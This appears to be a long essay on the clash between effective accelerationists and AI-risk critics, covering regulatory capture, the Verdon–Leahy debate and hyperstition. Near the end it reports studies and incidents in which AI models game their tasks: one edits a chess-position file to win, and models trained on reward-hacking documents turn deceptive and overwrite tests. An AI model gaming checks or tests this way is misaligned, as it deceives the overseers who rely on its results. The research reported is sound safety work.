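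Economists have taken this kind of argument seriously since 1971, when George Stigler proposed that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Europe's 2018 privacy law is a modern example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent soon after it took effect. The market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google gained relative to smaller firms, although nobody had designed the law to help it.

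The argument that regulation favours large companies is strong against a licence that every AI developer would need, because a large company can afford the paperwork and a student can't. But it is weak against the laws that Leading the Future has mostly been fighting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small start-ups are exempt from those duties.

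The list of donors is also hard to reconcile with the view that regulation mainly protects the leading companies, since OpenAI's president would then have little reason to spend millions against it. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Michigan Public reported that Meta was funding committees to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta were both backing another. Some incumbents evidently expect the rules to hurt them more than help them. Anthropic, however, supports stronger safeguards, and may well hope that they will burden its competitors. Stigler's theory doesn't favour either side, because an industry can capture a government to get weak rules as well as strict ones.

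### When a motive matters

Accelerationists often reply that motives don't refute arguments, and they are right. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accuses Silicon Valley's elite of embracing effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. White says almost exactly the same about both effective altruism and e/acc. But the two movements give opposite advice about how fast to build AI, so if serving the rich made advice wrong, it would be wrong both to hurry and not to hurry.

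Motives matter when people have to rely on someone's word. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a new AI system is safe. An investor in it would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were, and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't. His assurance should raise your confidence from 50 per cent to only about 51. The same assurance from an independent tester, who calls safe systems safe 90 per cent of the time and dangerous ones safe 20 per cent of the time, should raise it to about 82. The investor's stake makes his opinion nearly useless as evidence, though it doesn't make the system dangerous.

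Readers can check much of the accelerationist case themselves, regardless of Andreessen's investments. They can look up Nordhaus's estimate, for example, or work out the losses from a year's delay. They can't do the same with the claim that the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible, because much of the relevant evidence is held by companies whose owners would lose money if the risk were significant. Anthropic's warnings also call for some skepticism, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Independent testing would help, but the manifesto lists "risk management" among its enemies.

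## Have the two sides answered each other's real arguments?

People who distrust each other's motives can still test each other's arguments in a debate. Verdon and Leahy did this on 3 February 2024, in a three-hour episode of Machine Learning Street Talk. This is probably the best-known debate between the two sides, so it is a fair place to check whether they answered each other's arguments.

### The debate with Leahy

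The moderator hardly intervened. Leahy asked most of the questions, and for the first two hours they mainly discussed Verdon's views. They spent a quarter of an hour on whether governments should ever ban a technology, then went on to leaded petrol, a device that could destroy the universe, dangerous aliens, and "is" and "ought". The podcast's chapter called "AI discussion" began almost an hour into the debate and lasted five minutes. AI came up again when they discussed publishing the design of a fighter jet. They then spent more than half an hour on institutions and regulation. The chapter on existential risk came near the end and lasted nine minutes.

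Both men gave some ground. Verdon accepted that some technologies might need banning, that growth wasn't the only thing he valued for its own sake, and that institutions would need work eventually. Leahy said he wasn't claiming to know when or how AI would go wrong, only that people who keep taking such risks will eventually be unlucky. He also said that he and Verdon had similar views of how the world works. Zvi Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes and mostly sides with Leahy, thought Verdon had asked Leahy some excellent questions that lacked good answers.

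Viewers disagreed about whom to blame for the slow progress. One placed himself between the camps but closer to e/acc in practice. He called the debate "insufferable" and thought Leahy had done worse, complaining that Leahy kept pushing Verdon's values to absurd extremes and took more than two and a half hours to say why anyone should fear AI. Another viewer replied that Leahy was right about everything, and that Verdon had been evasive for hours while Leahy tried to find their real disagreement.

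The second viewer thought Leahy had been making his case for AI risk all along, using Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it, and the second viewer took the universe-destroying device to stand for AI. But the first viewer pointed out that Leahy and Verdon disagreed about whether AI is a black ball. Everyone agrees that people shouldn't build a machine that will certainly kill them. Leahy needed to show that AI might be such a machine, and Verdon needed to explain why he thought the risk was low.

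Unlike Verdon, the first viewer also named a warning sign. He said people would probably need to slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. About a year later, the research group Palisade reported that an OpenAI model, told to beat a strong chess program, sometimes edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. The researchers had given the model access to that file, so this was a much milder case. But naming a warning sign in advance at least makes it possible to discuss whether it has appeared.

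### The debates that didn't happen

The two sides had discussed AI more directly five months earlier. *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025) republishes a nearly four-hour audio debate that Shapira had with Verdon, bayeslord and others in September 2023. They argued about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, when a tool becomes an agent, and whether hardware limits would hold back better software. They spent more than twenty minutes on why an AI might be hard to switch off, over twice as long as Leahy and Verdon later spent on existential risk.

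Shapira adds that Verdon has been "too chicken" to debate him since. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon also backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks and turned down the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, even after Patel offered to stream the conversation live without a moderator. Verdon accused Patel of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies.

By 2026 Verdon was saying that he would "verbally joust with anyone". He said this to one of the makers of the documentary *Machine God*, after Hsu interviewed him for it at Manifest, a Berkeley conference that attracts many people worried about AI. The film-maker told him that someone there had objected to giving him a platform. If that person thinks Verdon is dangerously wrong, refusing to hear his best arguments makes it harder to show others why.

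### The modest claim and the bold one

Verdon's opponents often accuse him of making a bold claim, defending a more modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold claim once the critic leaves. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic the "motte and bailey" in 2005, after a type of medieval castle. The bold claim is the bailey, a pleasant courtyard where people lived but which was hard to defend. The modest claim is the motte, a fortified mound they retreated to when attacked.

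Mowshowitz made this charge after the Leahy debate by describing three versions of Beff Jezos. "Actually Based Beff Jezos" ("based" is internet slang for admirably unconcerned with what others think) makes reasonable claims and is willing to discuss trade-offs, and Mowshowitz said he would happily work with him. "Bold Based Beff Jezos" makes sweeping claims and gets carried away with physics. "Caustic Based Beff Jezos" insults people on Twitter. Jezos switched between the first two during the debate, sometimes within minutes. The third appeared only afterward, when Jezos accused Leahy of calling for violence.

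That accusation was unfair. Leahy had used a violent thought experiment while arguing that societies must limit competition. Even a viewer who agreed with him found it inappropriate, but it wasn't a threat, and Verdon had taken it calmly at the time.

Verdon's 2026 interview with Hsu is a clear example of the shift from bold to modest claims. Verdon told Hsu that "my message has always been to accelerate or die". After Hsu raised the worry that some experiments might go very badly for humans, Verdon said that "all I've been arguing for" was the need to maintain variance and keep exploring. Later in the interview, he again described the choice people face as "accelerate or die".

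The claim that variance is good doesn't support the bolder claim that everyone should develop AI quickly. If half the world's countries developed it quickly and the other half slowly, there would be more variance than if they all hurried, and everybody could learn from the comparison. Someone who wanted only variance should therefore be pleased that some people choose to go slowly, whereas Verdon thinks those people will die out.

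He may sincerely believe both claims, and people often defend the part of their view that they find easiest to explain. The shift is still a problem because listeners persuaded that exploration is good may think they have heard an argument for speed.

Verdon is fairly open about why his tweets are much bolder than his conversation. He told one of the documentary's makers that nobody reads a long, careful tweet, whereas he can "ship like 100 tweets per day" and reach far more people. He saw himself as fighting for space in people's minds, because policy follows opinion. He tells those who dislike his style that "you can't argue against the results".

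A style that spreads any message well will also spread a false one, so its popularity isn't evidence that the message is true. The style's results are also mixed. In October 2023 Ezra Klein predicted that treating society with contempt would turn people against the politics of growth, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2023). Three years later accelerationists had allies in the White House, but most of the public was wary of AI. Job losses and data centres probably contributed more to that wariness than tweets did, though the tweets are unlikely to have reassured many people.

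### Is e/acc only a joke?

Mike Solana, who edits the technology publication Pirate Wires, wrote in *Thot Police* in December 2023 that e/acc isn't a cult or even a movement, but "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". On this view, most of the objections would be pointless, because anyone who analyses e/acc's thermodynamics is taking a joke seriously.

Mowshowitz replied that a meme doesn't come with manifestos, loyalty badges in its followers' profiles or declared enemies. One of his readers called this a quarrel about the word "movement", since people who share a joke can do all those things. They can, but Verdon himself rejects Solana's description. On the March 2023 call transcribed by diyhpl.us, he said part of e/acc was something he had been "working on my whole life". In 2026 he called e/acc a philosophy, looked forward to expanding the movement, and said people who had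 been depressed about AI wrote to tell him it had saved them.

Solana's description fits many of the people who simply like technology and enjoy annoying those who don't. The New Atlantis similarly observed that e/acc's supporters were surer of what they were against than of what they were for. But nobody should cite a joke as a reason to leave AI unregulated, and if e/acc is offered as a serious reason, people are entitled to check whether it is a good one.

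### What the critics get wrong

Some critics describe e/acc as the worship of entropy, as if its members wanted to hurry the universe towards a final state in which nothing more can happen. Verdon told Leahy that he wanted to maximise free energy, not entropy. He doesn't have in mind something like a forest fire, which produces plenty of entropy but builds nothing.

Critics are wrong to say that Verdon's goal is entropy, which he regards as a by-product of using energy, but the mistake is understandable. Civilisation has to use up the free energy it captures, and doing so creates entropy. Each joule used up at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, adds 1/300 of a joule per kelvin of entropy, so a civilisation that used a thousand times as much free energy at that temperature would produce a thousand times as much entropy. One viewer of the debate thought Verdon should have said that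 he wanted to maximise the rate at which free energy is dissipated, which would be closer to his writings and to what the critics say.

Leahy spent another six minutes asking about the false vacuum, whose collapse would destroy everything it reached. The question was a fair test of Verdon's claim to get his values from physics, but a weak objection to developing AI quickly. The viewer who disliked it showed that the same reasoning can be used against Leahy. If he wants AI progress to stop, he should want humanity to die out, because that would stop it. A defender of Leahy answered that stopping AI was only a means, and probably a temporary one, but Verdon could say the same about growth.

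Critics also sometimes rely on each other's descriptions instead of reading the founders. When Mowshowitz wrote that Verdon would welcome humanity's death, a reader complained that Mowshowitz had spent more time on what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed than on what Verdon had written, and then quoted the *Notes* at length. Another defender pointed out that Verdon expects markets to keep AI friendly, so accepting machine successors doesn't commit him to accepting a massacre. His trust in markets may be badly mistaken, but critics have to argue against it, not just show that extinction would be terrible.

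### The Forbes unmasking

Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos on 1 December 2023, after matching recordings of their voices. Solana reported that the journalist, Emily Baker-White, and her editors had decided that naming him was in the public interest. Solana called this absurd for a man with 50,000 followers and a very young company. He also accused her of hinting at a link to white supremacy, because the article mentioned that Nick Land had popularised hyperstition and had embraced racist views. Solana found nothing in Verdon's posts to support such a link, and borrowing one idea from Land doesn't make someone a racist, any more than borrowing one from Marx makes someone a communist.

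Many of Verdon's opponents took his side when Forbes revealed his name. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Open Thread 305*, said that he disagreed with Verdon but that revealing an anonymous writer's name "isn't acceptable", and blocked Baker-White in sympathy. Alexander had closed his own blog for a time in 2020 because The New York Times planned to print his surname. Mowshowitz also condemned Forbes, and said he hadn't seen anybody defend its decision.

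Forbes had a reasonable case, since readers had good reason to want to know that Verdon was campaigning against restrictions on AI while starting a company that makes AI hardware. He has since said that he set out to steer American policy. But Forbes could have reported that an AI chip company's founder ran the account without naming him, and his name doesn't make any of his arguments better or worse. Verdon has said that he wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status, and that his prestigious job would probably have helped him.

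The affair made the two sides less willing to talk. Solana told his readers, "We have to stop talking to people who want to destroy us", meaning journalists such as Baker-White. He also guessed that her real targets were Andreessen and Tan. That guess does no more to answer her article than a critic's guess about Andreessen's investments does to answer his manifesto.

### Is fear of AI just anxiety?

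When Hsu asked Verdon what he says to someone at a party who fears that AI will kill everybody, Verdon joked that he first asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He then argued seriously that anxious people can't bear uncertainty, so they try to control the future, even if that prevents everything good that might have happened. For example, he said, an anxious person would want to step in if he put his water bottle on the edge of the table, where it might fall and drench the cameras.

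Anyone who owned the cameras would also move the bottle. Doing so is easy and might prevent an expensive accident, so it is sensible whatever the person feels. Verdon's real point is that slowing AI, unlike moving a bottle, could mean giving up a great deal. That may be true, but it is an argument about losses and risks, and it doesn't depend on whether the other person is nervous.

Anxiety can distort people's judgement. In 1983 the psychologists Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews found that anxious patients rated their own risk of unpleasant events higher than other people did. This would be a good reason to discount people's fear of AI if that fear were the only evidence of danger. But the people Verdon is answering also make arguments about how developers train AIs and what the AIs do in tests, and a calm person can check those arguments.

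Optimism distorts judgement too. In a 1988 study of nearly 3,000 new business owners, Arnold Cooper and colleagues found that a third rated their own chance of success at ten out of ten. Verdon told Hsu that he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to try to reinvent the computer chip. A founder may need that optimism, and if he fails he mostly loses his own time and his investors' money, but it is less useful for estimating a danger to everybody else. If temperament were enough reason to dismiss somebody's opinion about AI, Verdon's opinion would have to be dismissed as well.

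### Does imagining a disaster bring it about?

Verdon's other counter-attack is hyperstition, his warning that people who dwell on an AI catastrophe make one more likely. He compares this to driving, where a car tends to go where the driver is looking.

Verdon reasonably points out that people who study dangerous viruses to prevent an epidemic may let one escape. Many scientists suspect that the flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it closely matched strains from the early 1950s. Verdon also says that people who feared superintelligence described it so vividly that businessmen decided to build it. Sam Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in advanced AI and had helped DeepMind find funding, which is good evidence that warnings can backfire.

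But the viruses escaped because people were handling them, not thinking about them. Warnings often help prevent what they predict. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Good drivers also look for hazards, and learners in Britain have to pass a test of how quickly they notice them.

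Verdon doesn't follow his own advice. He told Hsu that he almost didn't want to think about a world government controlling AI, then described one in detail so that people would prevent it. He also imagined a stagnant civilisation that decides it needn't think about asteroids, until one wipes it out. If he thinks ignoring asteroids is dangerous, he needs to explain why ignoring the dangers of AI would be safe.

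A language model trained on thousands of stories about treacherous machines might come to behave like those machines, because language models learn from what people write. To test this, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of such text and compare how they act.

Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early version in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They wrote one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often cheats to get a higher score in training, and another claiming it never does. Neither set showed a model how to cheat. A model trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter and deceive, and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check its work. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious misbehaviour.

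In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They varied how much the models read about AIs behaving well or badly, then asked them to choose between a good action and a harmful one in a range of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to about half, and filtering out discussion of AI lowered it to around 30 per cent. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 per cent. The differences shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers trained the models further to act as assistants.

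These experiments support a narrow version of Verdon's claim, that what people write about AI can affect how AI behaves. His call for more hopeful stories also looks better than his critics might have expected, since hopeful documents had the largest effect. But the models were small by current standards, and choosing an answer in a test is different from acting in the world. In addition, novelists and film-makers wrote many of the stories about murderous machines long before anyone worked on AI safety.

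The results don't support his advice to stop thinking about the danger. The researchers found the problem because they were worried about it, and a developer can fix much of it by changing a model's training data, without asking anybody to stay silent. The experiments also make it harder to believe that AIs will turn out well by default. If a model's choices can depend this much on which stories it was trained on, somebody has to check what it learned from them before releasing it.
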